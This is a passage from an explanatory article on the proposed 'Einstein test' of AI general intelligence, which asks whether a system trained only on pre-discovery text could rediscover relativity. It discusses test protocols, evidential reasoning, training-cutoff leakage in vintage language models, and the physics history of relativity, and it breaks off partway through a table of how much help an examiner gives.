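# Historical-discovery tests of AI and the measurement of general intelligence

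## The Einstein test and what it is meant to show

The Einstein test is a proposed test of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system trained only on material from before a great scientific discovery has to make that discovery itself. The best-known version comes from Demis Hassabis, who was chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind when he described it at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru on 17 February 2026. According to IISc's published transcript, *Fireside Chat* (2026), he proposed training a system with a knowledge cutoff of about 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis called this "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system".

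He repeated the idea the next day at a summit in New Delhi, calling it the "Einstein Test", according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea umană* (2026). Hassabis had described an earlier version at the All-In Summit in September 2025, in an interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. That version's cutoff was 1901, and its target was instead special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time.

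The candidates for such a test are mostly language models, programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues, and that absorb much of what the text contains. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developers intend to include no text. Current commercial models have recent cutoffs, so they can all explain general relativity, but this is no evidence that they could have discovered it. A model with a 1911 cutoff could not have learned the theory from its training text, provided that no later trace of it leaked in.

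AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition. Hassabis defines it as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and says his definition has not changed in the 20 to 30 years he has worked on the subject. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he added on another occasion, "And I mean all." He sets the bar there because the human brain is the only known example of a general intelligence.

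He finds today's systems weak against that standard in creativity, long-term planning and learning after training. He also finds them uneven, and in New Delhi he called them "jagged intelligences". He gave the example that they can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make mistakes in elementary mathematics when a question is worded in a certain way (Asianet Newsable, 2026). He said a true general intelligence should not have that kind of jaggedness.

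The connection between the definition and the test is not obvious. The definition concerns breadth, and the complaint about jaggedness amounts to saying that exceptional ability in one area is little evidence of ability in others. Yet passing the test requires only one exceptional achievement. In Bengaluru, Hassabis moved from the definition to the test without arguing for the connection. The two still appeared together in October 2026, when Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that Hassabis had shortened his forecast for AGI to two or three years.

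The test fits better with what Hassabis admires in scientists. In a conversation with Manyika in *Daedalus* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he names Einstein as one of a few people whose leaps of intuition seem to come from nowhere. According to heise online, he also holds that AI will have to produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not just solve equations or prove conjectures.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had arrived at a similar idea in early 2025. In *The Einstein AI model*, he describes himself as a straight-A student who could predict exam questions but turned out to be a mediocre researcher, because he found it very hard to question what he had learned. He thinks it is a mistake to picture Newton or Einstein as scaled-up good students. Copernicus, for example, proposed that the earth moves around the sun, which contradicted everything in what Wolf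 calls his training dataset. In Wolf's view, the hard benchmarks of the time, such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, reward the good student because they consist of difficult questions with closed answers that somebody already has.

In a postscript, Wolf suggests a better benchmark, which would test whether a model starts to ask the right questions about a recent discovery it should not yet know about, a modern equivalent of special relativity. Unlike Hassabis's version, which requires building a model out of old books, this test can use an existing model, because the discovery falls after that model's cutoff. Wolf concedes that such a topic is hard to find when models train on nearly everything. His test also examines the questions the model raises, while Hassabis's would examine the theory it produces.

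Wolf applies the same standard to "move 37", which surprised Go players when DeepMind's AlphaGo program played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. He considers it a straight-A answer to a question already defined by the rules of Go. In his view, the Einstein-level feat would have been to invent Go. According to Fortune (2025), he told an audience in June 2025 that the scientific counterpart is to ask the truly original question. If he is right, a test in which the examiners supply the question does not measure the most important part of discovery.

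### The protocol of Benrimoh and colleagues

Neither Hassabis nor Wolf explained how to run such a test. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure in *The Einstein Test*, a two-page opinion article in the May 2026 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. They mention Wolf's post and a 2025 interview with Hassabis as signs that others were converging on the idea. Three of the article's five authors had already described the test in a longer preprint, also called *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025), which fills in several points that the article covers only briefly.

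The developers first submit their system's architecture, specification and training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and keeps it secret from them, because a team that knew the target in advance could tailor the system to it. The preprint adds that the system should work without extra tuning by its developers for that case.

The committee then provides a curated dataset of all the knowledge available before the breakthrough. The system can train on this dataset and consult it during the test. Testers check that the system had no other source of knowledge during training, except any simulation of the physical world that the committee supplies. No existing commercial model could take the test, because the training data for each one includes the breakthrough. The candidate would have to be a new system, built by the same method and trained from scratch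 on material from before the breakthrough.

The testing team must next tell the system what to work on. It gives the system the problems that scientists of the period could not solve, without pointing to facts that only hindsight shows to be crucial. In the preprint, historians of science would reconstruct the questions that moved the discoverers before they made their discoveries. Benrimoh and colleagues also want to avoid giving the system the impression that an answer exists, so that it can conclude there is none. Their own example suggests how difficult it will be to keep hindsight out. For special relativity, both papers would have the system explain time dilation or the behaviour of light and electromagnetic waves, but time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, is a consequence of the theory the system has to find.

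A team of experts acts as the system's research assistant while it works. If the system requests experimental results that existed at the time, or that the techniques of the time could have produced, the team provides them. If the experiment was not feasible, the team says so, and the system may devise its own method, which the team must then carry out. The preprint allows the team to refuse an experiment only if it is prohibitively expensive compared with what the original discovery required.

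The run ends when the system announces that it has succeeded, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. The experts then formally verify its answer and compare it with the historical discovery. To succeed, the system must produce a solution that is formally equivalent to that discovery or supersedes it. The preprint therefore keeps to physics and mathematics, where experts can show that two differently worded theories are equivalent. It also excludes discoveries made by luck, such as penicillin, and those that exhaustive search could reach, which its authors say include the periodic table. For some cases they consider a graded score, based for example on how close the system comes to the correct value of an orbit or a particle's mass.

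The 2026 article does not specify the limits on time and computing power, how to select the experts, or how many breakthroughs, and of what kind, a system must reproduce to pass the test as a whole. Benrimoh and colleagues had written in the preprint that reproducing one breakthrough would be remarkable and reproducing five or ten would be extraordinary.

A system that did well would then take a prospective version of the test, in which it would receive all current knowledge and be asked to produce new breakthroughs in a chosen area. The examiners would no longer have a known answer to compare with its results. In the preprint, this stage is also meant to show whether the winning systems' ability carries over to other fields. They would start with problems in mathematics and physics, where others can verify the solutions, and then move to political or biomedical problems. The protocol therefore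 leaves generality to be examined after the historical test.

In 2025 Benrimoh and colleagues presented the test as a sign of "superintelligence", meaning intelligence far beyond the human level. In 2026 they presented it instead as a test of whether AI can produce transformative science of a kind that only a few celebrated humans have achieved. This is a smaller claim than one of AGI, because a system could produce such science and still be unable to plan a journey or follow a conversation.

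### From a result to a conclusion

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The Einstein test has a strong claim to construct validity as a test of the ability to produce a revolutionary theory in physics, because a candidate must produce one to pass. Drawing a conclusion about general intelligence from the result requires a further inference, which differs depending on whether the candidate passes or fails.

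A pass shows general intelligence only if nothing short of general intelligence could pass, and a failure shows its absence only if every generally intelligent system would pass. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying of a system that passes, "if yes, it's AGI". The institute's transcript does not contain those words, although his phrase about a true test of a full AGI system comes close.

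A pass can be much stronger evidence than a failure. Let G be the claim that the system is generally intelligent. A pass is evidence for G to the extent that P(pass | G) is larger than P(pass | not G), and a failure is evidence against G to the extent that P(fail | G) is smaller than P(fail | not G). Suppose that one in a hundred generally intelligent systems would pass, and one in ten thousand other systems. A pass then multiplies the odds on G by 100, while a failure multiplies them by 0.99/0.9999, or about 0.99, which barely changes them. These figures are invented, but on any test that nearly all systems fail, whether or not they are generally intelligent, a failure barely changes the odds and a pass can change them a lot.

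Hassabis's remarks on jaggedness weaken the inference from a pass to general intelligence. If one system can win a mathematics medal and still make mistakes in school mathematics, another might derive general relativity and make mistakes on something equally simple, so P(pass | not G) may not be tiny. A defender can answer that a discovery of this size draws on many abilities together, such as absorbing a literature, seeing which anomaly matters, keeping to a plan for years, and dropping a line of thought that has gone wrong. That is plausible for people, but whether the same abilities occur together in machines is an empirical question that a pass alone would not settle.

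On failure, Benrimoh and colleagues are cautious. They say that they cannot rule out superintelligence in a system that fails, because AI systems benefit from large, high-quality datasets and the record before a historical cutoff is much smaller than today's. A method that failed with the books of 1905 might succeed with everything written since. They then partly take this back. Human brains have developed human-level intelligence in every period, from little text and very varied experience, so something in the construction of the brain must be responsible, and a machine with an equally good construction ought to manage on old data as well. What they finally conclude is modest: at least some of the systems that go on to become superintelligent will pass. That is compatible with most of them failing. (Nearly every human being would fail too, which is awkward for a test of human-level ability.)

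### The charge of novelty detection

A more basic objection is that the test detects only novelty. If the cutoff holds, the correct answer was absent from the training data. On this objection, a pass therefore shows that the answer was new to the system, but not what sort of process produced it. A calculator also produces new answers when it correctly multiplies numbers that nobody has multiplied before, and no one takes this for intelligence. Any further conclusion from a pass has to rest on the nature of the answer and the way the system reached it.

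A system with a sound training cutoff cannot look up the answer to Hassabis's proposed test, because only the examiners have it. *The Einstein Test*, by the pseudonymous blogger novawritesforall, is therefore wrong to call the proposal "a lookup table wearing a lab coat". A related objection, close to Wolf's worry, still holds. The examiners know where there is a discovery to make and direct the system to it, while a physicist in 1911 had no such assurance.

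The case for the test starts from the problem that a model may only be recalling what it seems to discover, which affects almost any test of discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to separate rediscovery from memorisation by stripping the technical vocabulary from known scientific discoveries and posing them as puzzles. But a model that has read the solution may still recognise the puzzle. A training cutoff keeps the solution out of the training data, if no later material leaks in.

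Physicists can also check a system's answer by comparing it with general relativity, which a century of measurements supports. If the system instead proposed a revolutionary new theory, they might need decades to decide whether it was true.

The Einstein test calls for more than an examination does. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, argues that Einstein could not have reached general relativity by generalising from observations, because there were too few, or by deduction, because he lacked the axioms to start from. The missing step is abduction, the proposal of a hypothesis that would explain the facts. Zahavy thinks that language models could plausibly do the deductive work from Einstein's assumptions but cannot come up with the assumptions themselves. If this account of the discovery is right, a pass would be evidence of an ability that high marks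 in mathematics do not reveal. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) also argues that a new conceptual idea, which people can understand once it is explained and then build on, would be much more conclusive evidence than a black-box computation.

This is a good answer to the calculator comparison. Nobody has a mechanical procedure for producing theories like general relativity, so if a system produced one without having read it, intelligence of some kind would be a reasonable explanation. It is a weaker answer to the question of breadth, since abduction in physics is only one of the many abilities in Hassabis's definition. It also depends on the training cutoff, because a pass may be recall if the training data contain even one popular account of curved spacetime from the 1920s.

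## What a training cutoff can and cannot rule out

Several groups have trained language models from scratch on text from before a historical date, as the Einstein test requires, and have found it hard to keep later knowledge out. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call these vintage language models, a phrase they credit to Owain Evans. They trained their own model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and when they released it in April 2026 they knew of no larger vintage model. They cite Hassabis's question about general relativity as an example of what such models could test.

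Levine and colleagues report that some later knowledge got into talkie, which contradicts their description of vintage models as "contamination-free by construction". Such knowledge can get in at nearly every stage of the work.

### Making a vintage language model

Developers first need text they can date. Talkie's developers collected books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. Later text can still get in, since a catalogue may give a modern document an old date, and an old book may include a later editor's introduction or footnotes.

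In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a subtler fault in the training data for TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. Nearly 98% of its 54 billion tokens come from digitised books in Harvard's library, and the filter used the main date in each catalogue entry. For a journal, that date can be the year of the first issue, so volumes from decades later got through if the journal began before 1913. Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers to such volumes, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the other about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The same fault could ruin an Einstein test, because *Annalen der Physik*, which published Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity, dates back to the eighteenth century. A filter of this kind set to 1901 could let the 1905 volume through.

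Next, software has to turn scanned pages into text, and it makes many mistakes on old print. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on text from conventional recognition software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same works, using the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer recognition systems, built on modern AI models, are more accurate, but the team found that they sometimes insert modern facts into the old text. The talkie team is now developing its own recognition system for historical documents.

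The developers then filter the collection for anachronisms. The talkie team used a program that discards whole documents containing telltale sequences of words, but it missed some. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his New Deal laws. (Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to an earlier version with 7 billion parameters in their main text, and to the 13-billion version in a caption.) They add that the larger model has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Famous events and ideas, including general relativity, are presumably the hardest to filter out, because so many later documents mention them.

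A document can also leak an answer without stating it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), a paper on testing forecasting models on past events, describes how documents written after an event can carry information about its outcome even if they don't contain the test question. For example, a 1925 physics textbook might never mention Einstein but still leave out the aether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. A model trained on that textbook would have a hint that no one had in 1901.

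Training on the filtered text adds little risk of its own. Luo and colleagues derived TypewriterLM's list of tokens from the old text to keep out modern vocabulary. But a model does lose something by learning only from old documents. To measure this, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web pages. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of training computation. On average it did better on standard benchmarks, but removing the questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were close on basic language understanding and numeracy. The team suspects that poor text recognition and a different mix of subjects explain the rest of the gap.

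A twin model trained on modern text addresses the worry of Benrimoh and colleagues that a system might fail the test only because the historical record is small. If the twin can do comparable work and the vintage model cannot, the method is probably not the cause of the failure. But the comparison is imperfect. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that no available model differs from a vintage model only in its cutoff, because the subject matter and quality of the text also differ.

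At this point the model can only continue a text. The evaluation of *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a set of models trained on Polish text from before 1918, had to work within this limit. To make a model answer questions, developers train it further on examples of requests and good responses. Nearly all the ready-made examples come from modern people or modern models. Levine and colleagues made their own from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. But they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, grade talkie's responses, and trained talkie to earn higher grades. Its average rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. Finally, they trained talkie on its conversations with another Claude model.

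Talkie's developers concede that using modern models in its training shaped its behaviour anachronistically, and report that the earlier version spoke in listicles after this training. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) also names this reliance on modern models as a possible source of contamination, besides later text in the training data. GPT-1900, the model behind Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis project, had even more exposure to modern models, since according to Luo and colleagues it learned from responses that they wrote freely.

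Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting each response in their examples to words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected any response that broke this rule. A modern model still wrote the requests for the first thousand examples, which people then checked. A version of TypewriterLM wrote the requests for the other 287,860.

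*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) uses a looser method, in which a modern model sorts existing examples and keeps those it classifies as "timeless". This is meant to exclude facts that could go out of date, which is sensible for the economic research that point-in-time models are used for. It would be risky in an Einstein test, because laws of physics do not go out of date in this sense, so an exercise in the mathematics of curved spacetime could pass as timeless.

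The examiners would question the finished system, so the cutoff must hold there as well as in the base model. Yakura and colleagues make this a condition of their own experiments with talkie.

### How sharp the cutoff is

Developers can check a cutoff by measuring how much later events surprise the model. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that did come next, its surprise is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. Adding up the surprise over a passage and dividing by the passage's length in bytes gives a figure that is comparable across passages of different lengths and models with different tokens:

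bits per byte = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / B

Here n is the number of tokens and B is the number of bytes, which is close to the number of characters in plain English text. A 200-character sentence with a total surprise of 200 bits scores 1.

Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". The surprise rose after 1930, most markedly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues did the same with 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. The vintage models' surprise began to rise around their cutoffs and stayed higher afterwards, while the surprise of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed roughly flat.

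These averages show that the cutoffs had an effect, but a few leaked facts would hardly change the averages. Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about 1,744 individual events that a modern Gemini model could explain and date correctly, and had Gemini mark the answers. The conversational version of talkie gave the right year and some correct further information for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and for none of the 1,025 after it. When the year did not have to be right, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. When it did, the version of TypewriterLM that recalled the most events scored 6.2% before its cutoff and 0.1% after.

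The low figures for later events are weak evidence that little had leaked in. A model that can recall only 6% of the events it should know about might also fail to recall much of what had leaked. The version of talkie without conversational tuning recalled 2.9% of the earlier events, less than a tenth of what the tuned version recalled, although both were trained on the same 260 billion tokens. A test like this can evidently miss much of what a model has absorbed. By the stricter standard, it detected no leaks in talkie, although talkie's developers had found traces of the Second World War.

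*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) examines the cutoff of a classical Chinese language model with 983 million parameters. Liu aimed to train only on works composed before 1840, but the open collections of old Chinese books don't give publication dates, so Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection had little from after 1644 except stray late material, some of it from the twentieth century. When Liu gave the first model a list of reign names ending with that of the emperor who ruled in 1840, it gave the highest probability to the first character of the next emperor's reign name.

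For the second attempt, Liu had a modern language model classify the books by date and deleted paragraphs that contained later names. A search for signs of later writing that the cleaning had not used still found at least four books apparently written after 1840 and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a single medical classic.

Liu then measured the new model's surprise, meaning how poorly it predicted the text, on a history compiled between 1914 and 1927 that covers the years 1645 to 1911 in order. Some years may be harder for any model to predict, so he divided the result by a modern model's surprise on the same passages. This relative surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. The same comparison gave about 1.00 for modern general-purpose models.

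Liu found that relative surprise rose gradually, from 0.88 for the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.45 at the end of the period. The rise starts before 1840 because the court chronicles that make up much of the later material stop at 1820, and officials compiled those of the next reign only in 1856. Liu confirmed this with smaller models. Adding the later court records and some other late books to the training data lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the models trained with and without these additions began to differ in the 1820s, where the added records start. The method therefore measures how much text about a period a model was trained on. None of Liu's tests would have detected the late material that remained.

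The gradual drop in coverage before a cutoff is a problem for the Einstein test even if no later text leaks in. People go on writing about an event for decades, so a collection that stops in 1911 will contain less about the physics of 1908 than about the physics of 1880. The lag should be shorter in physics than at the Chinese court, because journals appear promptly. But the problem behind a discovery often takes shape in the last few years before it, and a vintage model's training data will cover those years least.

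### Substitutes for retraining

Training a model from scratch is expensive, and the resulting models are still weak. Wolf's version of the test uses a strong modern model instead, as do post-cutoff benchmarks, which consist of findings published after the tested models were trained. Both depend on knowing the cutoff date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers state a cutoff to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and do not guarantee that the model knows nothing later. Its knowledge may extend a few months further. The release date is a safer limit, unless the developer later adds new information to the model's standing instructions.

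For older discoveries, an examiner could tell a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested this on three kinds of knowledge. The instruction worked in about 82.5% of cases when the question asked directly about a later fact, about 70% when it asked about a word whose meaning had since changed, and about 19.2% when the later fact was only a cause of what the question asked about. In one example of this last kind, the model has to behave as if it were 2018 and predict the year of the next Tokyo Olympics. The right answer is 2020, but a model trained on data about the Covid-19 pandemic may say 2021, even though the question doesn't mention the pandemic.

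Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with less than 16% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) instructed the model to restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. On a stricter measure with indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. Just asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered it to 25.1%, perhaps because the model then retrieved later facts. The paper's best result for any model was 71.2%. Its percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones because it kept only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff.

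Even complete success in these experiments would not be enough, because the later knowledge would still be in the model's parameters. Success means only that the model gives the answer someone at the earlier date would have given, or at least changes its answer. In a discovery test, later knowledge can also have an indirect effect. A model that never mentions general relativity may still be guided by knowing which of the puzzles of 1911 turned out to matter. *TEMPO* (2026) describes a more thorough approach, which trains a modern model to respect a date, but it measures leakage as the share of claims that cite later information, so it would miss knowledge that guides an answer without appearing in it.

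Another possibility is to remove the knowledge from the model. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes making a model forget a known result and its "forget-closure", meaning everything that leads to it, including statements of the result, paraphrases, intermediate steps and longer, indirect chains of reasoning. The examiners would then give the model permitted axioms and tools and ask it to derive the result again. Yang suggests starting with mathematical theorems, because a proof-checking program can verify the answer, and with algorithms, because a hidden set of test cases can.

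Yang reports no experiments, and he acknowledges that existing unlearning methods have serious weaknesses. Some only suppress an answer that the right prompt can bring back, and a little further training can restore knowledge that seemed to be gone. The idea itself also has a difficulty, because the model can derive the result from the permitted axioms only if they imply it, so the examiners cannot remove everything that implies the result. They have to decide which steps to leave in, and that decision determines how hard the test is. They can at least list the steps in mathematics, but for a theory like general relativity they would have to decide which parts of modern physics reveal it.

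Examiners can also leave the knowledge in place and disguise the question, as Mishra and colleagues did by removing technical vocabulary. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small experiment on whether disguising a question prevents recognition. A 20-billion-parameter model had to choose which of two theories reinterpreted the existing description. In the relativity case, the alternative was the physicist Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which kept the aether. The experiment used three historical cases and two constructed ones, each repeated twelve times. With the real names, the model was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With every name replaced, it was right 48% of the time, and 53% when the statistics on how well the theories fitted the data were also missing.

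Relativity was the exception, with 100% in all three conditions. Its equations contain the factor (1 − v²)^(−1/2), where v is speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and the model could recognise this algebraic form whatever letters were used. Renaming the variables therefore failed to disguise the discovery that the Einstein test is about. Disguising the algebra too might help, but it could also turn the question into a different problem.

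The researchers conclude that on these cases the model behaved as though it was recalling an answer, not judging. Recall may not explain all of the fall from 87% to 48%, because accuracy also fell on the two constructed cases, from 83% to 25%, and a model is unlikely to have read about those. Meaningful names help a reader understand a problem as well as recognise it, and the researchers note that renaming is known to affect accuracy even in school arithmetic. The experiment used only five cases and one fairly small model, so it supports little more than a warning about famous examples.

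### Three senses of "new"

Even if a cutoff holds perfectly, what it shows about an answer depends on what "new" means. Yang's list of things to forget helps separate three senses of the word.

An answer's wording is new if no similarly worded sentence occurs in the training data. A text search can check this, but passing means little, because a paraphrase of a textbook would also pass.

An idea can count as new to a model if no document in its training data expresses it in any words. A training cutoff is meant to ensure this, but it does so only if nobody published the idea before the cutoff. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and they remained little known until 1900. A model with an 1899 cutoff that stated these laws might have learned them from Mendel's paper.

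Finally, an idea's components can be new, meaning that the training data lack even the concepts and techniques needed to assemble it. No cutoff guarantees this, and requiring it would be unreasonable because human discoveries nearly always use existing components. Einstein, for example, got the mathematics of curved spaces from earlier mathematicians.

The strongest result we can expect from an Einstein test is a new idea made of old components. A calculator's answer to a new multiplication also comes from familiar components. The two cases differ in how much lies between the components and the answer, which a cutoff date does not measure.

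### After recall is excluded

talkie's attempts at programming show how much a clean cutoff can leave open. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models, and modern models of the same design, HumanEval, a set of problems in the programming language Python. Each model saw a few Python functions as examples and had a hundred attempts at each problem. Text from before 1931 contains no Python, so recall is about as unlikely here as it can be. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, but they improved slowly and steadily with more training computation. Their correct programs were all either simple one-line programs or slight changes to the examples.

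In the best of the published examples, the model saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the first function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but a model that makes small random changes to an example could also produce this answer within a hundred attempts. The training cutoff cannot rule out either explanation, because neither involves recall. Choosing between them would require looking at the failed attempts as well, or posing similar problems that a one-character change does not solve.

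A correct theory of gravity would be far harder to reach by luck than a minus sign, but it would raise the same kinds of question: how many attempts the system made, what the examiners' wording gave away, and whether the system can use the theory on problems it has not yet seen. The main experiments in *Null Controls* give a reason to expect these questions to matter. In one of them, excluding one kind of wrong explanation did not establish the right one. A test for labelling patterns inside language models with the concepts they appear to represent rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless candidates, but an independent check confirmed the labels of only 45% of the real patterns the test accepted.

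The cutoff is still necessary. For a modern model that has read the textbooks, P(pass | not G), the chance of passing without general intelligence, is close to 1, so a pass is almost no evidence of general intelligence. Examining the model's reasoning would not help much, because it could have read accounts of Einstein's reasoning too. The number of attempts, the size of the step and the reasoning become useful evidence only once recall is excluded. Recall is hard to exclude for now. Luo and colleagues name the Einstein test as an application that needs leakage-free models, and they expect leakage to get worse as vintage models grow.

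## Relativity as a test question

Einstein built both theories of relativity on other people's work, so what a system would have to discover depends on what physicists had published by the training-data cutoff. Hassabis's cutoffs, 1901 for special relativity and about 1911 for general relativity, both leave a surprising amount of the answer in the training data.

### What special relativity left to discover

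Late nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in the aether and that the earth moved through it. Light travelling out and back over a distance L should then take slightly longer along the direction of the earth's motion than across it:

time along = (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)

time across = (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

The earth orbits the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so if v is the earth's speed through the aether and c is the speed of light, v²/c² is about one part in a hundred million. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared two light beams travelling at right angles by combining them into a pattern of light and dark bands. They expected the pattern to move by 0.4 of a band when they turned the apparatus, but it moved by less than a twentieth of that.

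George FitzGerald in 1889 and Lorentz in 1892 suggested that objects shrink along their direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), which makes the two times equal. In 1895 Lorentz also introduced a "local time", t − vx/c², where x is the position along the direction of motion. He used it as a mathematical aid because it gave the equations of electromagnetism nearly the same form in a moving system as in one at rest. In a 1900 book, Joseph Larmor worked out that electrons in moving matter would orbit more slowly, an early form of time dilation. In the same year Henri Poincaré interpreted local time physically, as the time moving observers' clocks show if the observers set them by exchanging light signals and assume that light takes equally long in both directions.

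All of this was in print by 1901. By early 1905 a system could also have read a 1904 paper in which Lorentz gave the full transformation between a system at rest and a moving one:

x′ = γ(x − vt), t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Its training data could also have included a lecture in which Poincaré listed the principle of relativity among the general principles of physics and imagined a new mechanics in which nothing can travel faster than light.

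Einstein derived the same transformation in June 1905 from two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and so is the speed of light in a vacuum. Lorentz had needed assumptions about electrons and the forces that hold matter together. Einstein also dropped the distinction between true time and local time and, as Zahavy recounts, took t′ to be "time plain and simple". Two observers in relative motion can then disagree about whether distant events are simultaneous without either being wrong. Poincaré had described the same way of setting clocks, but he kept the aether and the true time of observers at rest in it.

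The remaining discovery was therefore mostly a new understanding of equations that physicists already had. A system with an early 1905 cutoff would have an advantage over Einstein, who had not read Lorentz's 1904 paper.

### What a 1911 corpus already contains

Einstein began work on gravity in 1907, while writing a review of relativity. He realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel their own weight. This led him to the equivalence principle, which states that gravity and acceleration have the same effects in a small region. He concluded in the review that gravity slows clocks and bends light. In a 1911 paper he calculated that starlight grazing the sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and asked astronomers to look for the effect during an eclipse.

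A corpus that runs through 1911 therefore contains the equivalence principle, Einstein's reasons for it and a prediction to check. It also contains the mathematics of curvature, which Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had set out by 1901. Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein wanted the finished theory to meet. At least three were in print by the end of 1911: the equivalence principle, agreement with Newton when gravity is weak, and the stress-energy tensor, which describes matter and energy as the source of gravity. The main idea missing from the corpus is that gravity is the curvature of spacetime.

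Einstein reached that idea in 1912 and asked his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, for help. According to Zahavy, Grossmann identified the right measure of curvature and came very close to the final equations. The two men then rejected these equations because a mistaken assumption about static fields made them seem not to reduce to Newton's law when fields were weak and static. In 1913 they published a different theory, the *Entwurf* ("sketch"), with ten complicated equations that had no clear geometric meaning.

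By the summer of 1915 Einstein knew that the *Entwurf* gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and could not account for rotation, and he returned to the earlier approach. He submitted four papers to the Prussian Academy in November. The last, on 25 November, contained the field equations:

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, and the right side the matter and energy in it, multiplied by a constant.

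A week earlier, Einstein had used an almost finished version to explain the orbit of Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun, its perihelion, advances by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the pull of the other planets can explain. In general relativity the extra advance on each orbit is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the sun's mass, and a and e describe the size and elongation of the orbit. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 per century. Einstein also had to double his prediction for starlight to about 1.7 arcseconds, because the equivalence principle alone had given him only half of the bending. The curvature of space adds the other half. Two British eclipse expeditions reported 1.61 and 1.98 arcseconds in 1919.

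To test whether a system could find the equivalence principle for itself, examiners would need a training-data cutoff before December 1907, when Einstein submitted the review. But this would also exclude Hermann Minkowski's 1908 account of space and time as a single four-dimensional geometry, which Einstein later relied on, so no cutoff date can include all of Einstein's tools without including some of his ideas. Deleting his papers from a later corpus would be more precise, but examiners would also have to find and delete every discussion of them by other physicists.

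### How much the examiner gives away

The wording of the question can supply as much of the answer as the corpus does. An examiner testing whether a system with a 1906 cutoff can produce general relativity could choose among six levels of help, each adding to the one before.

| Help | What the examiner might say | What is left to the system |
|---|---|---|
| No question | "Here is the physics literature." | Everything, including the decision to work on gravity |
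| A field | "Improve our understanding of gravity." | Finding something wrong with a very accurate theory |
| An anomaly | "Explain the extra advance of Mercury's perihelion." | Deciding whether to blame an unseen planet, Newton's law or something deeper |
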